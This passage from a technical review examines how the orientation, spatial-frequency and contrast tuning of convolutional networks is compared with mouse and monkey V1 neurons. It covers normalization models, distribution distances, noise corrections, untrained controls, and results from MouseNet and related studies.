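For example, if n = 2, σ = 1 and P = 4, then C50 = 1/√4 = 0.5. A neuron with dᵢ = 1 responds with 0.125 at a contrast of 0.5 and 0.2 at full contrast. A neuron with half the input, dᵢ = 0.5, responds a quarter as strongly at both contrasts.

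C50 depends on how strongly the stimulus drives the pool, and a neuron's own input affects only Rmax. All neurons that share a pool should therefore have the same C50 for the same grating. A grating that drives the pool weakly, with P = 1, raises C50 to 1. Rotating the grating changes dᵢ. If the pool contains all orientations equally, P stays the same, so a neuron's orientation curve has the same shape at every contrast. A second grating laid over the first can reduce a neuron's response without driving that neuron. If it raises P from 4 to 8, the first neuron's full-contrast response drops from 0.2 to 0.11.

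### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

The unit with opposing inputs performs no division, and its contrast curve consists of two straight segments. A Naka–Rushton function with n = 2, C50 = 0.13 and Rmax = 0.31 still explains about 98% of its variance across the eight contrasts, enough to pass the strictest cutoff in the table. The function is flexible enough to fit most curves that rise and level off, and it can be derived equally well from a leaky membrane in a fish's retina or a pool of cortical neurons.

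Cortical neurons may also inherit their saturation from their input. In the model of *Two Potential Mechanisms of Spatial Attention in Early Visual Areas* (2008), the input from the LGN already saturates, with an exponent of 1.3 and a C50 of 0.3, and the cortical neuron turns this input into firing through a power law. The power law makes the response accelerate at low contrast and the saturating input makes it level off, which reproduces the S-shaped curve of cortical neurons. Camillo and colleagues list other candidate mechanisms for normalization in the brain, including inhibition, excitation and the temporary weakening of synapses with use, and conclude that no single one is consistent with all the observed effects.

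In cat recordings by Koch and colleagues, neurons surrounded by others with the same preferred orientation saturated more than neurons in mixed neighbourhoods. C50 was 0.27 at one example site and 0.43 at another. The team reproduced the difference in saturation with a model in which neighbours excite each other and each neuron's response is then divided by a term that includes the response itself and the activity of an unoriented inhibitory cell. A version that divided by the pooled activity of the neighbours also gave more saturation in uniform neighbourhoods, so contrast curves could not rule it out. However, it broadened orientation tuning where the recorded tuning was narrow, and it mispredicted the responses to overlapping gratings.

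Network experiments can likewise separate the explanations by measuring orientation tuning at several contrasts. Divisive normalization with a pool evenly mixed across orientations predicts the same tuning width at every contrast, while a threshold narrows tuning at low contrast because only orientations near the best one still evoke responses above it. Constant width alone doesn't prove division, since a network without biases also has it. In marmoset V1, Nowak and Barone found that the median width for briefly flashed gratings at low contrast was 76% of the width at high contrast. The figure rose to 85% when they gave the neurons time to adapt to each contrast.

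In a network, an experimenter can also run tests that are impossible in an animal, such as setting the biases to zero or removing a normalization step and measuring the curve again. The contrast can even be raised above 1, as long as the software does not clip the pixel values. In a network with only filters, rectifiers, pooling and biases, the response at each phase is made up of a finite number of straight segments, so at extreme contrasts it follows a straight line, usually with a nonzero slope. Under the normalization equation, the response instead approaches a maximum.

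## Testing whether network units and neurons match

Researchers must decide how similar the tuning curves and indices of mouse and network need to be to count as a match. Lima and colleagues compared the average tuning of their network units with published ranges for mouse V1. They used these ranges as what they called a biological reference and did not claim that hidden units and neurons are equivalent. A stricter approach is to treat the network as one more mouse. Researchers run the same experiment on it, compare whole populations, and test whether the network differs from the mice by more than the mice differ from each other.

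### Running the same experiment on both sides

Published averages are rarely enough to test whether units and neurons match, so the researcher needs the neurons' responses on individual trials. The network should get the same gratings as the mouse, matched in orientation, contrast and spatial frequency in cycles per degree. The same program should then compute the indices for units and neurons. If it subtracts the minimum from each unit's tuning curve, it must do the same for each neuron's, since this step alone can raise a gOSI from 0.36 to 0.5.

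Exclusion rules are harder to match between neurons and network units. Many experimenters keep a neuron only if its response to gratings stands out from its trial-to-trial variation. A network unit has no such variation, so even a tiny response passes. The rule works for units only if the researcher first adds noise to their responses.

The researcher should choose the layer before looking at the results, as with the assumed field of view. Suppose someone tries eight layers with four fields of view each, and all 32 combinations are equally good. If chance errors in the score have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.10 too high on average.

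The layer that best matches a mouse visual area can depend on image resolution. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, looked for the layer of VGG16, an image classifier, that most resembled each visual area of the mouse. When they gave the network higher-resolution images, the best-matching layers were deeper. A researcher who has no good reason to prefer one layer in advance can choose a layer using data from half of the mice and run the test on the other half.

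### Distances between distributions

Two populations with a mean gOSI of 0.3 can be very different. In one, every neuron might be close to 0.3, while in the other, half might be close to 0 and half close to 0.6. A comparison of whole distributions detects this. Let F(x) be the share of neurons with a value of x or less, and G(x) the same share for network units. Two common distances are

- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves;
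- the earth mover's distance, W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx, the area between them. It equals the average distance by which one would have to move the units' values to turn their distribution into that of the neurons.

Suppose four neurons have gOSIs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For four units with gOSIs of 0.11, 0.21, 0.31 and 0.41, D is 0.25 and W is 0.01. For units with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, D is still 0.25, but W is 0.1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (D) shows that a quarter of the population is out of place, but not how far. The earth mover's distance (W) measures how far in the units of the property itself, so for the base-2 logarithm of spatial frequency it is in octaves.

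Preferred orientation is circular, so 179 and 1 degrees are only 2 degrees apart. The earth mover's distance should use the shorter way around the circle between two angles. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is unsuitable because it changes with the angle chosen as zero.

A significance test is a poor substitute for the distance, D, because it can miss a large difference when the sample is small and detect a trivial one when the sample is large. With 100 neurons and 100 units, D has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 of each, the threshold falls to about 0.019.

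### Combinations of properties

A network and a mouse's visual cortex can have the same distributions of gOSI and preferred spatial frequency even if no unit has the same combination of these properties as any neuron. This could happen if half of the mouse's neurons were sharply tuned and preferred coarse gratings, and the other half were broadly tuned and preferred fine gratings, while half of the network's units were sharply tuned and preferred fine gratings, and the other half were broadly tuned and preferred coarse gratings.

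Researchers can detect differences in how properties combine by computing the earth mover's distance in two or more dimensions, after dividing each property by its spread among the neurons so that no single property dominates. They can also train a classifier to tell neurons from units by their indices. If the classifier does no better than chance on new examples, the test has detected no difference in the combinations, but a weak classifier or a small sample can also produce that result.

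Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024), in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, compared combinations of responses without choosing indices in advance. They recorded 640 V1 neurons in awake mice while gratings and patterns of dots or short line segments drifted in eight directions. They then mapped the neurons so that those with similar responses over time lay close together. The mouse neurons spread almost continuously across the map. Units of VGG16 and ResNet50, another image classifier, fell into separate clusters, although most of the ResNet50 units had response profiles like those of V1 neurons.

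Most clusters corresponded to a single channel. All units in a channel share one filter, so some of the clustering follows from the convolutional design. Repeating the analysis with one unit per channel would show how much clustering remains.

### How noise raises selectivity

Mazurek and colleagues simulated a neuron with no orientation preference, adding random noise to ten trials per direction. The index that compares responses at the preferred and orthogonal orientations was 0.58 instead of 0. This happened because the analysis treats the orientation with the largest response as the preferred one, and in this neuron only noise made one response larger than the others. The neuron's gOSI was much closer to 0. But gOSI cannot be negative, so any random variation between orientations raises its average above 0.

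We can estimate the size of this error by assuming that an untuned neuron's responses to 16 orientations are unrelated random numbers, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the program subtracts the minimum before computing gOSI.

1. The responses average 0.5, and the lowest of the 16 averages 1/17, or 0.059. After subtraction, they add up to about 16 × (0.5 − 0.059) = 7.06.
2. Each response has a variance of 1/12. In the sum of the arrows, the horizontal and vertical components each have a variance of 16 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 0.667, which is a standard deviation of 0.816.
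3. An arrow with two such random components has an average length of about 0.816 × √(π/2) = 1.02. Subtracting the minimum does not change this, because equal arrows in evenly spaced directions cancel.
4. The gOSI is therefore about 1.02/7.06 = 0.145.

With Gaussian noise, the result is about 0.125. The strength of the noise doesn't affect this value, because it scales the vector sum and the total response equally. Averaging over more trials therefore does not lower the result for a completely untuned neuron if the program subtracts the minimum.

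Without the subtraction, more trials do help. If the noise on a single trial is as large as the mean response, the untuned neuron has an average gOSI of about 0.22 with one trial per orientation, 0.07 with ten and 0.035 with forty. A neuron with a true gOSI of 0.3 is hardly affected at ten trials, averaging about 0.305. Noise therefore mostly removes values near 0 from the neurons' distribution. A noiseless network with the same true tuning would still have those values, so it would seem to have too many unselective units.

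The remedy is to add noise to the units' responses too. The researcher scales the responses to the range of the neurons' firing rates, draws a random spike count for each presentation from a Poisson distribution, and averages over as many trials as the mouse had. The researcher then applies the exclusion rules and computes the indices, and should repeat the whole procedure many times with fresh noise. For calcium imaging with OGB-1, Mazurek and colleagues used a different noise model, with a constant part of 20% and a part equal to 10% of the response.

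The amount of data affects the comparison even for a detailed model of the cortex. *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* measured how quickly preferred orientations become unrelated as spatial frequency changes. The drop in correlation was 0.71 in a simulated network and 0.46 in mice. When the researchers cut the simulated recording from 80 seconds to 20, closer to the length of the mouse recordings, the network's value fell to just under 0.6, so about half of the apparent mismatch came from the model's longer recording.

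### How different two mice are

A distance of 0.1 between a network and a mouse is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two mice. Researchers often lack this figure because they pool neurons from all their animals. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) notes that neuroscientists generally average out variation between individuals, which prevents them from studying how individuals differ or what they have in common.

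If the recordings are separated by animal, the researcher can compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between every pair of mice and between the network and each mouse. All samples should be the same size, because smaller samples differ more by chance. Ringach and colleagues imaged 7,018 cells in 30 mice, or about 234 per mouse. Two random samples of 234 from the same population would have an average distance of about 0.08, so a distance of that size does not show that two mice differ.

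How well a network matches neurons can also depend on the recording method. *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports that preferred orientation shifted between gratings of 0.04 and 0.02 cycles per degree by an average of 30.2 degrees in recordings from inside single cells and 22.2 degrees in calcium imaging. The simulated network's shift was 29.8 degrees, which is 0.4 degrees below the single-cell value and 7.6 degrees above the calcium imaging value.

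The benchmark should therefore come from mice recorded with the same method as the comparison data, ideally in more than one laboratory. A network that falls within the range of one laboratory's mice may fall outside another's, because anaesthesia, cortical depth and choice of gratings all affect the results.

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) proposed making this comparison the standard for all models of the brain. For any chosen measure, they compare the distances between animals with the distances between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. For a model of a whole organism, they also require matching behaviour.

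Feather and colleagues recommend reporting the similarity between animals alongside the usual noise ceiling, which is the best score that the noise in the recordings allows. The similarity between animals is typically lower, so models can be closer to the limit than the noise ceiling suggests. They cite earlier work in which models of mouse visual cortex reached nearly 90% of the consistency between animals. That figure measures how well the models predicted responses, so it doesn't show that their units were tuned like neurons.

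With few animals, the statistical part of this test is too easy to pass. Three mice give three distances between mice and three between the model and a mouse. For two groups of three, the smallest p-value a two-sided rank-sum test can give is 0.1, so it cannot find a difference at the 5% level. The distances are also not independent, since each mouse contributes to several. It is safer to decide in advance how much the model's distance from the mice may exceed the typical distance between mice.

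### Controls

The untrained copy of the network should go through the same steps as the trained network, including the added noise and the exclusion rules. If tuning in both networks differs from tuning in the mouse by the same amount, training has not brought the network's tuning closer to the mouse's.

Random filters can be appreciably selective for orientation by chance. If a filter 11 pixels wide has independent random weights and is followed by a rectifier, a rough calculation gives an average gOSI of about 0.16 for gratings of 0.2 cycles per pixel. Subtracting the minimum response raises this to a little over 0.2. A trained network's gOSI should therefore be compared with this baseline rather than zero.

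When an untrained network serves as a control, its batch normalization layers usually still have their stored averages at default values, which can leave the responses on an unrealistic scale. Passing a set of training images through the network in training mode, without changing the weights, corrects this. A second control shuffles the trained weights within each filter, which keeps their sizes but destroys their spatial arrangement.

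Researchers can test whether a particular task matters by training the same architecture on the same images for other tasks. If a network trained to name objects and one trained to tell rotated images apart match mouse neurons equally well, the match is not evidence for object recognition in particular.

Each version should also be trained with several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training images, because thousands of units from one trained network are still a single example of what training produces. Lima and colleagues trained each of their eight architectures from three seeds. In part of their statistical analysis, they grouped the results by architecture instead of treating every network as independent.

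In simulations by Mazurek and colleagues, 9 to 43 neurons per group were enough to detect a moderate difference in selectivity with gOSI at the 95% level, depending on the noise. These numbers assume that the neurons are independent, but neurons from one mouse share that animal's brain state and recording conditions, so recording more neurons per mouse does not replace recording from more mice.

### Orientation selectivity from random wiring

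Untrained controls are especially important for orientation because simulated mouse cortex can become orientation-selective without learning. David Hansel and Carl van Vreeswijk made the theoretical case for this in 2012. Hansel's *Emergence of Orientation Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex without Functional Map* describes a simulated layer 2/3 whose neurons connect at random and receive input from layer 4 neurons with random preferred orientations. The total input to each neuron is almost untuned, but its spikes are strongly tuned.

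This happens because strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 400 excitatory inputs, each averaging 1 and varying with orientation by 0.5 above and below that average. The summed input averages 400 but varies by only about 9 above and below, because the inputs' preferred orientations are random and their variations largely cancel. Its gOSI is about 0.01. If untuned inhibition removes 390, the remaining input averages 10 and still varies by 9, so its gOSI is 0.45. Inhibition in the full model also has some random tuning, but the same cancellation occurs.

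*Orientation Selectivity in Inhibition-Dominated Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Sadeh and Rotter, 2015) found the same amplification with simpler model neurons, and the resulting tuning did not change with contrast.

In Hansel's model, layer 2/3 neurons receive inputs that already have preferred orientations. *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* instead gives cortical neurons randomly chosen inputs from unselective LGN cells. Some of these LGN cells respond to increases in light (ON cells) and others to decreases (OFF cells). If a neuron's ON inputs happen to lie slightly to the left of its OFF inputs, the neuron tends to prefer vertical stripes. Balanced inhibition again removes most of the untuned input. Selectivity persisted as the number of inputs varied from 25 to 100, whereas in earlier random models it declined as inputs were added.

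The chance imbalance between ON and OFF inputs differs between coarse and fine scales, so the model predicts that preferred orientation shifts with spatial frequency. The researchers found shifts consistent with this in mice, using recordings from inside 38 cells and calcium imaging of 606. But the tilted Gabor filter of Ayzenshtat and colleagues also produces shifts, so finding them does not prove that the wiring is random.

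*Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* adds evidence from young mice, whose visual cortex already responds selectively when their eyes first open. At that age, experimenters have not detected preferential connections between similarly tuned cells, though such connections appear later. The models show that random wiring can be enough for orientation selectivity, but not that the adult cortex relies on it alone.

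An untrained convolutional network does not test this theory, because it normally lacks the recurrent connections and the balance of excitation and inhibition. But both cases weaken the inference that a system with orientation-selective responses must have learned something about images.

### Regression and representational similarity

In the regression approach, researchers show the same images to the animal and the network and predict each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the responses of the network's units. Like most comparisons between networks and brains, this approach uses neither gratings nor tuning indices. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) applies it to macaque data, including the responses of 102 V1 neurons to textures and matched noise images. The method first reduces a layer's units to 25 combinations that help predict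 the neurons' responses, then fits the weights on some images and predicts the responses to others. The score is the median, across neurons, of the correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

Regression can hide large mismatches in tuning. The nearly flat unit from the earlier example has the response 10 + 0.2 cos(2θ) and a gOSI of 0.01, while a neuron with the response 1 + cos(2θ) has a gOSI of 0.5. Multiplying the unit's response by 5 and subtracting 49 gives the neuron's response exactly, so the correlation is perfect. Regression can also combine units with different preferred orientations to predict a neuron whose preferred orientation no unit shares. If a network contains many units unlike any neuron, the fit can give them weights near zero, so they need not lower the score.

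Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting weights. Shi and colleagues applied it to mouse responses to 118 natural images. For each of the 6,903 pairs of images, they correlated the two patterns of activity across all neurons. They did the same for a network layer, then measured how well the two lists of similarities agreed in rank order. A high score means that images that evoke similar activity in the mouse neurons also evoke similar activity in the network layer.

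This method does not show what individual neurons respond to. Suppose one unit responds only to orientation and another only to contrast. Replacing them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, produces two units that each respond to both properties. The Euclidean distance between any two activity patterns stays the same, so a version of the analysis based on these distances gives the same result.

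Shi and colleagues also used a method that reduces each population to its 40 strongest activity patterns and finds the directions in which the two populations correlate most. Reversible linear mixing of the patterns does not affect the result, so this method cannot detect such a change either.

The number of recorded neurons also affects these scores. When Shi and colleagues compared VGG16 with a random sample of its own units, small samples greatly reduced the similarity. They suggest using at least 2,000 neurons to estimate the score, and about 1,000 if the aim is only to find the most similar layer.

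Comparing tuning has the opposite weakness. It checks individual units on a few properties that neuroscientists understand, but two populations with the same grating tuning can still respond differently to natural images. Since the methods miss different things, a network may do well on one and badly on another.

### Using the differences between animals to choose the method

Researchers disagree about how flexible a mapping from network to brain should be. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose finding the most restrictive kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then using that kind of mapping between network and animal.

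One study tested several ways to map neural responses between mice, using electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, which saw 118 stimuli 50 times each. The strictest method, soft matching, pairs individual neurons with similar ones in the other animals. It predicted responses in held-out mice worst, and ordinary linear regression did much better. A mapping that also accounts for the nonlinear step between a neuron's input and its firing rate did better still. It roughly undoes this step, applies a linear mapping and then restores the step. These results are evidence against requiring a network to have a counterpart for every recorded neuron, since even another mouse would fail that test.

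Thobani and colleagues also map in both directions. If a network's units can predict mouse neurons but the neurons cannot predict the units, the network may contain features that the mouse lacks, which one-way regression would miss. In the mouse data, mapping in both directions could separate candidate models more clearly than mapping only from model to brain. However, experimenters record only a fraction of an animal's neurons and may have missed the ones needed to predict some of the network's units.

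The team developed its mapping on a simulated population of networks that differed only in their random seeds, with noise added to each unit's output. They acknowledge that these networks may not differ from each other as real brains do. Using several seeds can show how much training outcomes vary, but the standard for judging a match still has to come from recordings in animals.

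## What has been found in networks trained on visual tasks

Researchers have compared the orientation tuning of task-trained networks with that of mouse neurons, but apparently not their contrast tuning. The most thorough comparisons of tuning use recordings from monkeys, and most comparisons with mice use photographs instead of gratings. Nearly all of this work dates from 2018 to 2024, so the networks usually tested, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, are old by the standards of computer vision.

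### Orientation and spatial frequency tuning in monkeys

In 2021, researchers ran the standard V1 experiments on 13 trained networks and compared the results with published data from macaque monkeys. They assumed four fields of view, between 4 and 10 degrees, and treated several early and middle layers of each network as possible counterparts of V1, which gave 736 candidates.

The researchers measured 22 properties of each candidate's units, including preferred orientation, orientation selectivity, preferred spatial frequency, F1/F0 and the suppressive effect of a large grating. They sampled as many units as the original experimenters had neurons. They also rescaled each layer's outputs so that the median response to grey and the median strongest response matched those of monkey neurons. The score for each property was

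(1 − D₁) / (1 − D₂)

where D₁ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between units and neurons, as a share of the largest possible distance, and D₂ is the typical distance between random resamples of the neurons. With D₁ = 0.2 and D₂ = 0.1, for example, the score is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89.

For every property, at least one candidate scored above 0.9, but no candidate matched all 22. The best overall score was 0.81. For some pairs of properties, candidates that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. The median score was 0.96 for preferred orientation but only 0.41 for the diameter of the suppressive surround.

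A hand-built model of V1, with Gabor filters followed by simple-cell, complex-cell and normalization stages, scored 0.90. Its builders set the filters using monkey data, which explains part of this advantage. An off-the-shelf Gabor model scored 0.70, below many of the networks.

These results show that a trained network can come close to monkey V1 in its distributions of orientation and spatial frequency tuning. The comparison included no untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the match comes from training. The score of 0.81 is the best of 736, so chance probably raised it a little. None of the 22 properties describes a contrast curve.

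Across 52 combinations of network and field of view, those with a layer that better matched V1 made object-recognition errors more like people's (a correlation of 0.79). But those that scored higher on orientation tuning alone tended to make less human-like errors, so the overall correlation is not evidence that V1-like orientation tuning makes a network behave more like a person.

### Training with blurred images

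Training images affect which spatial frequencies a network's units prefer. Jang and Tong trained three versions of each of eight network architectures. They trained the standard versions only on sharp photographs, the weak-blur versions mostly on sharp ones, and the strong-blur versions on equal shares of images blurred by Gaussian filters with standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

Blur removes fine stripes but leaves coarse ones almost intact. A 4-pixel blur reduces the contrast of a grating at 0.1 cycles per pixel to about 4% of the original, while a grating at 0.02 cycles per pixel keeps 88%. A network that has to recognize blurred objects must therefore rely more on coarse patterns. When Jang and Tong tested the trained networks with gratings, the standard versions preferred the finest stripes, and the versions trained with strong blur preferred the coarsest. Training with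 blur also widened the range of frequencies that units responded to in most networks, particularly in the middle layers.

The strong-blur networks better predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons in two datasets, although the monkeys in the first had seen only sharp images. These networks also matched human brain scans better in early visual areas. The monkey predictions came from regression on complex images, so they are not direct evidence that the units' preferred frequencies had moved closer to the neurons'.

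Mice see much less detail than monkeys, so blur or low image resolution is an obvious thing to try in a model of mouse vision. Later experiments with low-resolution images, described below, improved predictions of mouse neurons' responses but again did not measure spatial frequency tuning.

### Orientation selectivity in mice

*MouseNet* (Shi, Tripp and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of a task-trained network's orientation tuning against mouse data. It presents a convolutional network of the same name, whose size and connections are based on measurements of the mouse brain.

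MouseNet takes images of 64 × 64 pixels, at about one pixel per degree, which is just enough to represent the finest stripes a mouse can see. The signal passes through a model LGN and V1, then through five areas in parallel. A final area receives the outputs of V1 and these five areas. Each cortical area has three layers. The number of neurons in the mouse determines the number of channels. For example, layer 4 of V1 has an estimated 108,623 excitatory neurons, and dividing this by 64 × 64 positions gives 26 channels.

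The team trained MouseNet to classify ImageNet photographs at this resolution. MouseNet chose the correct category 37% of the time, compared with about 60% for VGG16 trained on the same small images. The team then gave trained and untrained versions of both networks the static gratings, in six orientations, that the Allen Institute had shown to its mice. The selectivity index was the same as gOSI, computed without subtracting the minimum.

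After training, MouseNet's distribution of selectivity was closer to the mouse distribution than before, and closer than the trained VGG16's. The results were similar for lifetime sparseness, which is near 1 for a neuron that responds strongly to only a few stimuli. Training on photographs made the sparseness of MouseNet's responses to natural scenes much more like that of mouse neurons, while VGG16 improved less.

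This is evidence that training can bring orientation selectivity closer to the mouse's, but it is not a test of V1, because the comparison pooled all the units of each network and all the neurons in the mouse data. By the published channel counts, about 57% of MouseNet's roughly 713,000 units belong to its V1, while only about 36% of the mouse neurons came from V1. MouseNet's units are also copies of just 381 channels, so there are far fewer independent examples than 713,000.

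Noise also complicates the comparison, because a noiseless unit that responds to only one of six orientations has an index of exactly 1, while a noisy neuron almost never does. The networks' distributions therefore had sharp spikes that the mouse distribution lacked. Shi and colleagues showed that adding noise to the trained MouseNet smoothed them out. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two histograms bin by bin and ignores how far apart the bins are. Spikes can raise this distance even when the underlying selectivity is similar, so a fair test of training's effect would add the same noise to the trained and untrained networks.

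Training also had a less clear effect on the similarity between whole patterns of activity. In many parts of MouseNet, similarity to the mouse changed with training and sometimes fell. It tended to peak early or midway, while the network was still getting better at classifying images. By this measure, the trained MouseNet was about as similar to the mouse as VGG16, so the anatomical design helped with the selectivity of single units but not with population activity. The team concluded that classifying objects is probably the wrong task for a model of mouse vision.

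### Responses to gratings and moving patterns

Dyballa and colleagues compared combinations of response properties instead of single indices. Mouse V1 neurons formed a near-continuum, while the units of VGG16 and ResNet50 formed clusters. How far this result applies to grating tuning depends on the details of the experiment.

The team used electrodes to record from 15 mice, which could run on a floating ball. For comparison, they also recorded 1,149 ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, from three isolated retinas. The gratings drifted at 4 Hz and had a contrast of 0.5. The other stimuli were flows of single dots or short three-dot lines, either white or black on grey. Earlier work had shown that V1 neurons respond to such flows in ways that their responses to gratings do not predict.

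The paper describes the gratings as sinusoidal in its results and as square-wave in its methods. The difference affects spatial frequency tuning, because a square-wave grating also contains stripes three times as fine, at a third of the strength.

The analysis had three steps.

1. For each neuron and each stimulus, the researchers made a map of the average response over time for every direction of motion.
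2. They broke all these maps down into a small number of shared components, each describing a response to certain stimuli with a certain time course. Every neuron then had a weight for each component.
3. They linked neurons with similar weights and arranged them so that linked neurons lay close together.

Given only the responses of simulated orientation-tuned neurons connected in a ring, this method recovered the ring. For the real neurons, the researchers removed each neuron's preferred direction before arranging them. Two neurons that respond to coarse gratings in the same way can therefore be placed next to each other even if one prefers vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones.

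At one end of a path through the V1 continuum, neurons responded to every stimulus, and further along they became increasingly selective for coarse gratings. Orientation-tuned neurons that responded mainly to coarse gratings made up only 35% of the sample, and only 17% of all neurons responded significantly to coarse gratings and no other stimulus. A network that perfectly reproduced the grating tuning of these orientation-tuned neurons would therefore leave most of this V1 sample unexplained.

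The retinal cells, in contrast, fell into clusters. Several clusters clearly corresponded to known cell types, because their members' receptive fields tiled the retina.

For ResNet50, the team sampled 2,000 units from the network's fourth stage, with more active units more likely to be chosen. The stimuli drove the network about as strongly as photographs did. The units split into clusters even more sharply than the retinal cells did. Units also formed clusters in MouseNet and in a version of AlexNet trained without labels, two networks that other researchers had found to resemble mouse cortex.

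Timing may contribute to the clustering, in addition to the shared filters mentioned in the previous section. An image classifier processes each video frame separately, so its responses change only when the picture does. V1 neurons have their own delays and adapt to a continuing stimulus, and the analysis gives as much weight to timing as to stimulus preference.

Noise could blur real clusters in V1, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the retinal recordings were noisy too and still showed clusters. The V1 recordings were less stable, though, because the mice could run and their arousal could change, while the retinas were in a dish.

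Dyballa and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks do not represent visual features the way V1 does. Their result supports this for the population as a whole, though they also found good matches between individual units and neurons. They suggested testing whether recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the network, would make the arrangement more continuous. They used gratings of only one contrast, so their data contain no contrast curves.

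### Do untrained networks predict mouse neurons equally well?

Most other comparisons with mice measure how well a network predicts responses to photographs. Santiago Cadena and colleagues reported in a 2019 workshop paper that a VGG16 with random weights predicted the responses of mouse neurons as well as a trained one, or slightly better. If this were true of networks in general, their success in predicting these responses would come from the convolutional architecture rather than training.

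In *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* (2021), Conwell, Mayo and colleagues compared mouse visual cortex with 91 network architectures, each with trained and random weights. They used the Allen Institute's calcium recordings of responses to 118 natural scenes. They kept 6,619 excitatory neurons from six visual areas, all with highly repeatable responses that depended little on whether the mouse was running. The dataset also includes responses to gratings, but they left these out so that the test images would resemble the networks' training images.

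Whether training improved a network's match to mouse visual cortex depended on the method of comparison. In regressions predicting each neuron's responses, 17 of the 91 random networks did as well as their trained versions or better. These included AlexNet and all four versions of VGG, so the 2019 result was confirmed for VGG16. But averaged over all architectures, the trained networks did better. With representational similarity analysis, every trained network did better than its random version.

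Random networks may do well in the regression test partly because it uses so many predictors. Conwell and colleagues reduced each layer to 4,096 random combinations of its units, and a weighted sum of that many can reproduce many different patterns across 118 images. But the number of predictors cannot be the full explanation, because vision transformers and another non-convolutional design had just as many and gained the most from training in this test. Random convolutional networks seem to have an advantage because they apply the same filters everywhere in the image.

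A bank of Gabor filters did poorly on the same neurons, with an average correlation of 0.07 between predicted and recorded responses, compared with 0.18 for a trained ResNet50. The hand-built Gabor model did well in monkeys, but the two results are not directly comparable because that model was based on monkey data and had further processing stages. The difference is still a reason for caution about treating mouse V1 as a simple filter bank.

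Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, then varied the training task and the image resolution. They compared each network with two Allen Institute datasets, one recorded with electrodes and one with calcium imaging, again using 118 natural scenes. A regression fitted on half the images predicted the responses to the other half. The scores below are corrected for noise and combine several visual areas. The single-stream network is based on the first four layers of AlexNet, with extra connections that skip layers.

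| Network | Training | Image width | Score, electrodes | Score, calcium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | None | 64 pixels | 32.8% | 28.7% |
| Single-stream | Estimating depth | 64 pixels | 33.8% | 27.5% |
| Single-stream | Naming objects | 64 pixels | 36.2% | 29.7% |
| Single-stream | Contrastive | 64 pixels | 38.0% | 30.9% |
| AlexNet | Naming objects | 64 pixels | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| AlexNet | Contrastive | 64 pixels | 41.3% | 31.6% |
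| MouseNet | Naming objects | 64 pixels | 31.1% | 25.9% |
| VGG16 | Naming objects | 64 pixels | 33.2% | 27.1% |
| VGG16 | Naming objects | 224 pixels | 26.0% | 20.4% |

Contrastive training teaches a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The version in the table, which treats every photograph as its own category, gave the best predictions overall, and the best network reached 90% of the consistency between mice.

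These scores help explain the dispute. Training the single-stream network to name objects raised its score by 3.5 points on the electrode data but by only 1 point on the calcium data. A gap that small could easily disappear or reverse with a different architecture or sample of neurons. The training task also matters, since the network trained to estimate depth scored lower on the calcium data than the untrained one.

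Image resolution affected the score more than learning to name objects did. Reducing VGG16's images from 224 to 64 pixels raised its score by about 7 points on both datasets. Earlier tests with the larger images had therefore put the trained network at a disadvantage unrelated to its training.

The results suggest that training usually improves a network's predictions of neural responses, though often only a little, and that learning to name objects is not the most helpful kind of training. They do not show whether training improves tuning, since none of the scores involves gratings. Tuning and prediction scores can differ widely, as they do for MouseNet. Training had made its orientation selectivity more mouse-like, but in the tests by Nayebi and colleagues, the trained MouseNet predicted neural responses less well than the untrained single-stream network.

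### Which layer is most like mouse V1

Later layers of a network match mouse V1 better by these measures than the first layer does, even though the first layer has the most obvious Gabor-like filters. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the visual areas of the mouse were most similar to the middle layers of VGG16. V1 matched somewhat earlier layers than the other areas, which had no clear order among themselves. Conwell and colleagues later found the best predictions about a third of the way into networks trained on ImageNet.

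Both results are based on responses to photographs, and the best layer shifts with image resolution. They are still a reason to include middle layers when testing a network with gratings. A study of only the first layer could find excellent orientation tuning in units that otherwise model mouse neurons poorly.

### Contrast in image classifiers

Most research on contrast in task-trained networks has not used neural recordings. In *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018) tested eight image classifiers on 50,000 photographs at 11 contrast levels from 1% to 100%. Four of the networks, Inception-V3 and three versions of VGG, largely kept their accuracy down to 40% contrast. The accuracy of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets fell sooner as contrast decreased.

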